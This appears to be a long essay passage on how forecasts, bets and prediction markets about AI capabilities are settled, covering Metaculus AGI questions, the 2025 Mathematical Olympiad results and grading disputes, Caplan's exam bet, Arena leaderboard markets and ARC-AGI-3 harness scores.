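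A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by understanding the situation. For example, "she" is Mary in "Jane thanked Mary because she had helped", but Jane in "Jane helped Mary because she was feeling generous". The idea was that a machine would need common sense to get these right. But WinoGrande, the public set that Metaculus gives as an example, has been online since 2019, so a model may have seen the answers in training, and a high score today is weak evidence of common sense. Testers could write new sentences, but then somebody would have to show that they are as hard as the old ones.

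The SAT test is the only one with a written rule against contamination, which requires that a model's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. The 75th percentile, a score of 600 in 2016, is well within reach of current models, but a model could get every question right and still break this rule. Companies train their models on vast amounts of text from the web, where old SAT exams and practice papers are easy to find. To show that a model qualified, a company would have to search all its training data, and outsiders would have to trust the search. Since almost nobody doubts that current models can do school mathematics, giving them a newly written exam would be a better test than checking their training data.

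Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, was a famous problem for AI because the player gets few rewards and has to plan a long way ahead. The models that did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 would probably have a reasonable chance at it. The main obstacle today may be lack of interest, since a success would bring a company little publicity. The attempt could also be expensive, because a model that made four decisions a second would make 1.44 million in 100 hours, which would cost $14,400 at a cent each. The limit on playing time doesn't cover reading, which leaves a loophole. Players have published maps of all 24 rooms, and a model that remembers them is not exploring in the sense the question seems to intend.

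A single system has to pass all four tests. This was demanding when a program that played Atari couldn't discuss algebra. General models have made it easier, but it is now unclear what counts as one system. A model will probably need a persona to pass the Turing test, and it will need software to send it images and press the buttons to play the game. If "system" means only the model, it can use a different harness for each test, but if the harness is included, the same model with two harnesses is two systems.

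### Forecasts and disputes

Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI once stood at 18 October 2025. The date comes from *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a separate market whose traders at one point put the chance at 29%. One trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. That bet was sensible, but it reflects the wording of the question more than how intelligent AI is. The market also added a condition that industry experts agree, and a commenter objected that such experts are biased.

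People disagree about which of the four tests is the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only adversarial one. A model's developers can prepare for an exam or a game, but a judge can change the questions when a weakness appears. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, thought that only the Atari game remained, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides say which Turing test they mean. Mollick's view is easy to defend if five minutes with an ordinary person is enough, but much harder under the administrators' ruling.

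Metaculus has since tried to write a Turing question that doesn't depend on a contest. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines "long", "informed" and "adversarial" in the question itself. In October 2025 its 175 forecasters expected an AI to pass on 10 May 2029. If they are right, a machine will be able to win the bet for Kurzweil with less than eight months to spare, provided that somebody stages the session. The estimate may be too late, because most forecasters badly underestimated progress in the following year.

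The complaint that such questions measure the wrong thing applies to harder tests too. Metaculus has a companion question on a stronger form of general AI, which requires robotic skills and a two-hour Turing test with images and audio. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that eventually satisfies that question will deserve the name AGI. The market's creator worried that a model unable to develop new abilities for itself might meet the criteria. Traders gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but very little money was at stake. The creator decides the result based on their own feeling about the winning system, so the market replaces Metaculus's fixed tests with one person's judgment.

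The companion question can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first. A developer can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, a developer can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet them, or a committee can decide by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith.

Accepting the developer's statement is a practical way to handle tests that nobody runs, but it gives a company a say over a claim that could raise its value. Because the statement must be "credible", Metaculus can reject a boast, though this requires another judgement call. The committee is better suited to disputes, but it is less balanced than the one in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, where each side has a seat and an outsider can fill the third. A forecaster who disagrees with the question's author about what general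 intelligence is has no representative on the committee. Metaculus can also resolve the question as ambiguous or annul it, as it can with its other questions.

### Somebody has to run the test

Kurzweil and Kapor's rules have held up better than Metaculus's four tests, mainly because they depend less on the outside world. The rules require judges, competitors and a computer, all of which will exist in 2029, while Metaculus's tests require a particular contest to survive and a set of questions to stay off the internet. The rules also make clear who loses if nothing happens, which gives Kurzweil a reason to act. Metaculus's forecasters have no such incentive. They can wait for years, each assuming that a laboratory will eventually test a system on Montezuma's Revenge, so their forecast depends partly on when one will run that test.

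Parties who fix a test years ahead can deal with this by naming the person who will run it, setting aside the money and choosing a date. They also need a rule for replacing parts of the test that disappear or leak. For example, instead of relying on a public benchmark, they could specify "a set of 100 new pronoun questions on which college-educated people score at least 90%" and name someone to write them. The replacement has to be as hard as the original, or the parties could use the rule to change the bet.

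An early rehearsal would also help. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules allow sessions before 2029, and even a failed one would show whether the interviews work, how many trials a computer should have to pass, and what the committee does when its members disagree.

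## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: who may grade the machine

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) takes place every July with new problems and its own examiners, so people betting on what AI can do don't have to stage the test themselves. Each country sends up to six school students, who sit two papers of four and a half hours and write proofs for six problems in total. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the maximum is 42. In 2025 AI companies tried the same problems, and two of them announced gold-medal scores within days of the exam. People then argued mostly about who had marked the machines' answers and whether that marking counted.

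### Two forecasts and a market

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, looked for a concrete question to disagree about and settled on the Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the exams from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They bet no money, but in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* Christiano offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI succeeded.

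The bit comes from comparing the probabilities each man gave to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), which is 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made slightly different predictions. Christiano meant an AI built before the exam it sat. He took this condition from the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for an AI gold medal, which also required developers to release their system publicly before the first day. Yudkowsky thought that requirement foolish and restated his forecast as the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Under his wording, a model finished in December might count, although the solutions to July's problems would be widely available online by then.

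A Manifold user opened a market on the forecasts, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The user later confirmed that, after the two had been given time to confer, one man's word would be enough even if the other disagreed. A trader complained that this favoured yes. The trader was right, because Yudkowsky's word alone could resolve the market in his own favour. Manifold also opened a version with cash prizes, then cancelled it in December 2024 because the criteria were "not really good enough".

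Before the 2025 exam, traders argued over whether an earlier exam could count. One trader wanted OpenAI's new o3 models tested on the 2024 problems, and thought a gold should settle the market if OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't seen them. Another replied that o3 came after the 2024 exam, so it couldn't be an AI "built before the IMO". Christiano answered on Manifold that he would now judge only on the 2025 exam, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

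He also published the terms on which he would concede:

- The AI must solve enough problems completely to reach gold, with no partial credit.
- It has four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- It may generate many candidate proofs, but must choose one to submit for each problem.
- Nobody may adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best.
- The company may mark its own answers, as long as its conclusion looks "defensible".

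The last term favors the companies. Christiano expected little dispute over complete proofs and said he didn't want to quibble over 6 points or 7. If the marks were seriously in doubt, he would resolve the market to his own probability that the proofs deserved full credit, assuming a good team leader had argued for them. Shortly before the exam, traders put the chance of gold at 45%.

### How the Olympiad marks a proof

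Olympiad examiners call their marking process coordination. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the coordinators prepare a marking scheme for each problem, and a jury of the countries' team leaders approves it before the exam. After the exam, the leaders and the coordinators read the students' answers separately. Two coordinators then meet each team's leader and deputy to agree on a score. If they can't agree, they take the dispute to the "problem captain", who is in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the whole jury.

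Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, recalls a joke that this is an "organized fight", with leaders as defence lawyers and coordinators as prosecutors, though he found it friendlier. He marked a problem in both years. In 2024 his group's scheme listed 11 items, but two, worth a point each, decided almost every partial score. In 2025 the scheme was so strict that he repeatedly called over the problem captain to confirm it to a leader.

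The marking schemes are confidential, so an outsider with an incomplete proof can't look up how many points the gap loses. This matters less for a complete proof, which should get 7 points under any scheme.

A single point can decide a medal. The jury sets the thresholds after the exam and gives gold to about one contestant in twelve. In 2025 the gold threshold was 35, equal to full marks on five problems, and 45 students scored exactly that. It fell to 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Three of the six British students that year scored 22 and missed silver by one point.

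Christiano's terms allowed no partial credit, so an AI's score could only be a multiple of 7. It would have needed five complete solutions in either year, since four are worth 28.

### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, in a thread that Willison reproduced on his blog. An experimental model had worked on the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. It solved the first five problems and submitted nothing for the sixth. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently and gave the model a total of 35 points, settling the scores only when all three agreed.

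Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's own coordinators marked the answers by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

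Neither company could have lost a point and still won gold. If each of five proofs had a 95% chance of full marks from a strict coordinator, the chance that all five got them would be 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a system that good would have won silver nearly a quarter of the time. Christiano's terms were more forgiving here than the Olympiad's, since he had said he wouldn't argue over one point.

The timing of the companies' announcements angered many people at the event. The IMO's board had asked them to wait until about a week after the closing ceremony so that the students could have the attention. Harmonic, a startup that had also entered, waited until 28 July, and Google DeepMind announced its result earlier, with permission. OpenAI published within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company had spoken to one board member, who asked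 it only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so. He added that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version with computer-checked proofs, which it declined, and had never offered it one with proofs in ordinary language. Someone involved in the arrangements thought that OpenAI could have joined the other companies if it had asked.

Both accounts may be true. The dispute concerns courtesy more than mathematics, but it mattered in practice because OpenAI's proofs never went through the process that the other companies used.

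The value of that process is also disputed. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a blogger who was one of the Olympiad's graders, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of one AI company had approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. The blogger argued that opinions from a couple of graders are very different from marks endorsed by everyone responsible for the exam. Another grader pointed out that marks normally depend on discussion with team leaders and other graders, which keeps them consistent.

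Dolinar's statement answers part of this well. As head of the organisation, he named DeepMind and confirmed its score, which is stronger evidence than a conversation over dinner. But his confirmation doesn't show that the coordinators followed every step they follow for students, and it covered only the answers. Luong and Lockhart say in a footnote that the review did not extend to validating the system or its processes.

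For both results, the only evidence about the test conditions is what the companies said. DeepMind disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, along with general hints on Olympiad questions. It isn't clear whether the model could consult the collection during the exam, which a student may not do. Even careful marking would not reveal a wider problem raised by the mathematician Terence Tao, that a team could try the exam, do badly and never mention it.

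OpenAI's best defence of its marks was to publish the proofs. A reader who checked both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks for all of them, though OpenAI's solution to problem 4 was roundabout. Ernest Davis, who framed the mathematics task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, thought DeepMind's proofs could go into a textbook almost unchanged. He compared OpenAI's to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Another reader found one of OpenAI's proofs impenetrable. These are complaints about style, and coordinators are used to grading badly written proofs by teenage contestants. Anybody who found a real gap could have embarrassed OpenAI by pointing it out, so the published proofs are better evidence than the three medallists' marks.

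### How the markets resolved

After OpenAI's announcement, the price on the Christiano–Yudkowsky market jumped to 93%. According to a comment under Christiano's original post, the market had resolved yes by mid-November 2025, with Christiano's confirmation. The complaint that Yudkowsky could have settled it alone turned out not to matter, because Christiano, who had lost, agreed with the result.

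Christiano did better on a second forecast. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he said in advance would usually be number 6. Neither company's model solved it. He had mainly doubted that AI could handle hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and problem 6 was of that kind. Chen described the first five problems as surprisingly accessible and the sixth as brutal, so the exam gave little evidence of how models would do on problems of intermediate difficulty.

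Other markets on the same exam came out differently. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered only models that the public could use beforehand. A trader objected to a no because researchers had got five solutions out of Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro. The market's creator rejected this evidence because the researchers had given the model hints, and resolved the market no on 29 July. The creator argued that people who know the answers can nudge a model towards them, and that in the extreme case a prompt could contain the whole solution. The creator also offered to repay yes bettors double if the same prompting method got those models to gold, or close to it, on the 2026 problems. That is a good test, since nobody could have tuned the method to problems that didn't exist yet.

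A cryptocurrency market was to be settled by whether either of two outside prizes for AI mathematics, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, declared a winner. In the trades listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a share that paid a dollar on yes sold for a tenth of a cent. The traders may have been impressed by the proofs and still expected neither prize to declare a winner.

### Rules for AI entrants since 2025

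The obvious remedy is to write rules for AI entrants before the next exam. The regulations that the IMO published for 2026 cover hotel rooms, visas and when students may leave the exam hall, but they don't mention AI systems. OpenAI became a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. A rival or a sceptic could reasonably ask that coordinators not know whose proof they are marking, though the sponsorship doesn't mean they would favour OpenAI's.

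The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for school students, has gone further by announcing a separate track for AI models for August 2026. IOAI's *AI Model Track* describes this as a way to preserve the independence of the student competition. Under the rules of IOAI (2026), organisations register in advance and receive each set of three problems when the students start the matching round. They have six hours to submit answers, and the same software scores every entry. Registration makes it harder to withdraw silently after a bad result. But each organisation runs its own model, so the score can't show whether a person helped. The informatics olympiad held a looser AI competition in 2025, and IOI's *IC 2026 Feb minutes* (2026) record a plan to discuss a "more proper and formal" one for 2026.

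Automatic scoring is easier in those subjects because the answers are predictions or programs. An equivalent for the mathematical Olympiad would need human markers, or proofs written in a language that a computer can check.

### Caplan marks the machine himself

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, agreed to a bet in which he is both a party and the examiner. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would do well on his exams by 30 January 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once. Caplan will mark the answers on the scale he uses for his students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

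If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Caplan's, or to another economist they both accept. The referee can't change a mark, but can exclude the exam and replace it with Caplan's next most recent one. If the referee excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

Within three months, long before 2029, a reader had run GPT-4 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, well above the 60 needed for an A. That would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked GPT-4's answers to the same exam, trying to be as nitpicky as Caplan, and also gave an A. Caplan then tried a midterm from a new course, so that no earlier version could have been in the training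 data. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 got the top score, 74 out of 90.

He still refused to concede, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If *q* is the chance of an A on each exam and the exams are independent, the chance of at least five out of six is

6*q*⁵(1 − *q*) + *q*⁶

This comes to 85–90% when *q* is about 0.9. So within three months Caplan had gone from betting against the AI to expecting it to get an A on about nine exams in ten.

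Caplan's readers were less happy with the marking, which one called "capricious and arbitrary". A question on the new exam asked whether it makes sense for an effective altruist, someone who tries to do the most good per dollar, to fund an experiment on universal basic income. GPT-4 answered that an experiment could produce valuable data. Caplan gave it 10 out of 15, partly because it missed that the point of an experiment was to convince believers that the policy is misguided. A reader objected that Caplan was taking off marks because the answer disagreed with his politics. The reader has a point, but GPT-4 lost at most five marks this way and finished 24 above the line for an A.

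The bet has other weaknesses that neither man seems to have exploited. Caplan knows which answers are the machine's, though he could easily grade blind by mixing them with typed copies of his students' work. He also writes the exams and could make them harder, although that would hurt his students too. The rules could also favor the AI, because each successful appeal gives it another attempt, on an older exam whose questions and answers Caplan may have posted on his blog.

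The bet appears to still be open, with just over two years to run. In February 2025, traders in a prediction market gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. Models have improved so much since then that 7% now looks high.

### When to believe a grader with a stake

Caplan's reputation partly explains why Barnett let him mark the exams, even though they were on opposite sides of the bet. Caplan keeps a public list of his bets and has written a "Bettor's Oath" promising to stand by his words, as Metaculus describes. Publicly cheating a young researcher out of $500 would hurt him far more than the money would help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, trusted him with a larger sum. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* makes $5,000 depend on what is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan".

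Another, more general reason is that a verdict against the grader's own interest is hard to explain away. Suppose three graders judge whether a system deserves to pass. The figures below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The weight of a "pass" is the chance that the grader passes a deserving system, divided by the chance that they pass an undeserving one. The weight of a "fail" is the chance that they fail an undeserving system, divided by the chance that they fail a deserving one.

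| Grader | Passes a deserving system | Passes an undeserving one | Weight of a "pass" | Weight of a "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral examiner | 95% | 5% | 19 | 19 |
| Sceptic who loses if it passes | 70% | 1% | 70 | 3.3 |
| Developer who gains if it passes | 99% | 30% | 3.3 | 70 |

A pass from a reluctant sceptic is stronger evidence than one from a neutral examiner, even though the sceptic makes more mistakes overall. That is why Caplan's two A grades were so convincing, and why Christiano's concession ended the argument about the Olympiad for most people. A sceptic's low grades are weaker evidence, so Barnett would be right to appeal if Caplan gave the AI a string of B grades in 2029. OpenAI's marks for its own model would have been weak evidence if it had not published the proofs.

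Letting the sceptic grade the machine works only if the sceptic is willing to lose. Christiano had one bit of credit at stake and had already written down what would change his mind. Someone with $10 million at stake might never pass any system, and then it hardly matters how convincing a pass would be. A neutral examiner is also better when the sceptic doesn't know the subject, since a concession from someone who can't follow a proof is very weak evidence.

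Parties to a bet can benefit from both kinds of grader by letting the sceptic concede at any time and calling in a neutral examiner only if the sceptic refuses. Marcus and Brundage could do this task by task. If Marcus conceded the mathematics task, the judges would have one fewer task to argue about, and hardly anyone would suspect him of being too easy on the machine.

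## Markets that settle on a published score

A market can avoid disputes over graders by settling on a score that someone else publishes anyway. Polymarket, a website where people trade on events with cryptocurrency, does this in a recurring market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. A share in the right company pays $1, and the others pay nothing. Polymarket Explorer lists 12,396 traders and $6 million in trades for the market on the end of 2025.

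The number comes from Arena, a website that used to be called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the scores of models A and B, the chance that A wins a vote is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

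A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by two points wins 50.3%. In these markets, "best" therefore means most popular in blind comparisons, by any margin.

### Which table, which column, what time

The rules of Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7*, a small market on individual models that opened in August 2026, leave little to argue about:

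- **Table:** Text Arena, Overall, filtered for "Models".
- **Column:** "Rank".
- **Style control:** off, which Arena's page labels "Adjustments: None".
- **Time:** noon Eastern Time on 7 September.
- **Exclusions:** any model marked "AutoEval".
- **Ties:** the higher Arena score wins, including decimals that the page doesn't display. If the scores are still equal, the model whose name comes first in the alphabet wins.
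- **Unlisted models:** they all count as "Other".

Arena's style control setting corrects scores for presentation. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. When the setting is on, Arena estimates how much those features help and removes their effect from the scores.

AutoEval scores come from a program that Arena trained on past votes to predict which answers people will prefer. They went live on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, and Polymarket had excluded them by 21 August. People who write market rules have to keep checking the website those rules depend on.

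The company markets began with simpler rules. In Accrue's 2025 listing *Which company has best AI model end of August*, the winner was the company with the highest "Arena Score" when style control was off, and a tie went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. Mousterou (2025) had pointed out in January of that year that Google would beat xAI under the alphabetical rule. Polymarket also ran markets with style control on, such as the one in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September*. By June 2026 the alphabet mattered only if two models had exactly the same score, as Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June* shows.

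| Market | Column | Style control | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | Arena Score | Off | Company name |
| End of September 2025, parallel market | Arena Score | On | Company name |
| End of June 2026 | Rank | Off | Exact score, then company name |
| 7 September 2026 | Rank | Off | Exact score, then model name |

The newer tie-breaks are probably redundant, because Arena now gives every model its own rank in order of score. The main clause of the rules for the end of 2025 had a more serious gap, because it didn't mention style control. According to Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January*, style control was on by default a month later, so anyone who opened the page would have seen a different table from the one most of the main markets used.

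Polymarket has also set three different rules for what happens if the leaderboard disappears permanently. The June market would have switched to another source, and the September market would have resolved to "Other". Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* would resolve to "No".

Kalshi, a rival exchange, has a harsher rule for unlisted winners. Its market on the best coding model settles on the "Coding Average" on LiveBench, a benchmark that rewrites its questions periodically, as it stands at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, ignoring later revisions. If a company without a contract comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). In August a model from Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth with 82.47, behind a leader on 85.99, and a panel of eight forecasters gave an unlisted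 winner a 9.5% chance.

### The same votes, two winners

Suppose two models meet 1,000 times, and model A usually writes the longer answer. The votes below are invented.

| | Votes | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 440 | 360 |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |

With style control off, the score depends only on the vote total. A wins 52% of the votes, which puts it about 14 points ahead, so anyone who bet on A's company gets paid.

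With style control on, Arena adds a term for length. Let *d* be the difference in strength between the models and *s* the advantage of writing more. The log-odds of a win for A are *d* + *s* when A's answer is longer and *d* − *s* when B's is. The votes give

*d* + *s* = ln(440/360) = 0.20

*d* − *s* = ln(80/120) = −0.41

so *d* is about −0.10 and *s* about 0.30. If both answers were equally long, A would win only 47% of the votes. B now leads by about 18 points, and the other side gets paid. Arena's real calculation covers many models and several features of style at once, but it can reverse an order in the same way.

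Rounding can also change which company wins. Suppose xAI's best model has 1507.4 points and Google's has 1506.6, and the page displays both as 1507. Someone who applied the 2025 rule to the displayed scores would see a tie and settle the market for Google, but xAI would win under the 2026 rule.

None of these markets seems to have produced a well-documented formal dispute, which on Polymarket would go to a vote of token holders. But they have surprised people who followed the news more closely than the rules. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the model had taken first place on LMArena in every category. A trader couldn't tell from that result alone who was winning the August market, because the market used scores with style control off.

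The market on 7 September 2026 is a similar case. At one point traders gave two versions of Claude Opus 5 a combined 87%, and "Other" about 10%. But Claude Fable 5, which the market didn't list, led the table for the week to 6 September in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), with 1507 points. That table is relevant to the market only if it was made with style control off, rather than with Arena's default setting. In that case, "Other" was underpriced at about 10%.

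In October, a month after GPT-6 Astra joined Arena's text table, traders gave Google a 70% chance of leading at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. OpenAI's low odds were surprising because Astra had just come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but Arena's voters don't compare models on puzzle games.

### How a company can raise its score

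Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results privately. A company can therefore enter several versions and release the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few large companies had made heavy use of private testing. It found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the company released Llama 4. Willison records that the researchers became suspicious after they submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that it appeared in fewer comparisons than commercial models.

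Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the top score is probably partly luck. If the scores scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten is 1.54σ too high on average. In the study's simulation, ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, which implies a σ of about 65.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. LMArena seems to be right about luck, because the random error in a score after 3,000 votes is only about six points, far less than 65. But real differences between versions could produce a bigger spread, and LMArena thinks it is good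 if companies find their best model this way.

Even 11 points is a lot for a market, because the top ten models in the September 2026 table were within about 15 points of each other and the first two were two points apart. The two sides also disagreed about an experiment in which the researchers entered an identical model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained 15 points without improving its model.

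The study's researchers asked the anonymous models who owned them, a method that TechCrunch pointed out isn't foolproof. LMArena said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that private testing was open to any company.

Llama 4 is the clearest case of a misleading score. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because they didn't find it that good. Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Luck needn't have played any part, since the votes were for a model the public couldn't use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

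Arena's rules now address that problem. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The company must give the public access within two weeks and keep the model available for at least 30 days. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), said companies could choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The later version omits that statement.

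Companies may still test several variants of a model privately. Arena marks the score of the variant chosen for release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. Polymarket's September rules exclude AutoEval scores but not preliminary ones, so a model could win the market on the same votes its maker used to select it. A company's employees could also trade on the private results, which give them an early look at a future ranking.

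Traders could also try to vote for the model they had bet on, which would require recognising its answers. Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes in September. On a rough calculation, about 160 extra wins would have added two points to its score.

Arena can also change the scores by improving its method. In May 2026 it began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena added terms to correct for both biases. Arena warned in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that scores might "shift slightly" over the next month as it added older votes of this kind. Traders in markets that settled at the end of May therefore had to forecast the effect of a statistical correction.

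Arena has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. This doesn't show that the rankings are biased. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, but outsiders can't check the votes it keeps private.

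### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores systems on games instead of by vote, but its scores also depend on a setting, the harness used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, which let the model keep only its own notes between moves. It scored 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, a harness that also preserved its reasoning. A person using the standard harness would start every turn by reading their own notes, with no memory of why they wrote them. The percentage measures how few actions a system needs compared with people, not the share of games it finished.

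ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory affected Astra's performance far more than reasoning effort did. It did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

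ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models, and the adapter to test how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored on the standard harness. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

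Suppose a market asks whether "the score" of any AI on ARC-AGI-3 will exceed 90% in 2026. If it opened before September, 62.7% is the better score to settle it on, because ARC Prize's official scores had come from the standard harness and traders had based their prices on them. There is also a good argument for 99.9%, since ARC Prize ran the adapter test itself, on games it doesn't publish, and someone who wants to know whether an AI system can play these games well should accept that result. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so a market that opened after September has no default score, and voiding it would be fairest. The wording matters only for thresholds between the two scores, so a market on 50% would have resolved yes either way.

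A company's own announcement is a worse basis for settling a market, because its figures can change. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the live post gave 99.99%, according to The Next Web. Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A market on whether the rate was below 3% could have resolved either way, depending on when somebody checked. Kalshi's fixed hour is a sensible precaution, and saving a copy of the page would also help.

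### The trader who watched the wrong leaderboard

In 2025 one trader bet on rapid progress on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, because AI models often go from poor benchmark scores to excellent ones faster than people expect. xAI's Grok 4 then scored 16%, a big improvement at the time, but the market price didn't move. The trader became suspicious, read the rules carefully and found that Grok 4 didn't count.

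The market was about the prize contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, but the trader had been thinking of ARC Prize's public leaderboard. Contestants could use only about $50 of computing per submission and no internet services, which ruled out the leading commercial models. To win a prize, they also had to publish their solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest attracted 1,455 teams and that the best one scored 24%. The best model without such limits has since reached 96%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*.

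The trader was right about AI but misread the question. Both numbers came under the same benchmark's name, but one measured what the strongest models could do and the other what a small team could do cheaply without them. Traders could make the same mistake with ARC-AGI-3, where a small open-source model from Tufa Labs won the contest's first milestone prize, as Faisal reported.

### How far a score is from ability

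A published score settles a narrow question very well, because anyone can check which model ranked first in a given table at a given time, and neither side has to trust a judge's taste. The score is much weaker evidence of which model is best at any particular task. For example, a critic quoted by The Decoder found Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on Arena than small models with "little to no real-world knowledge".

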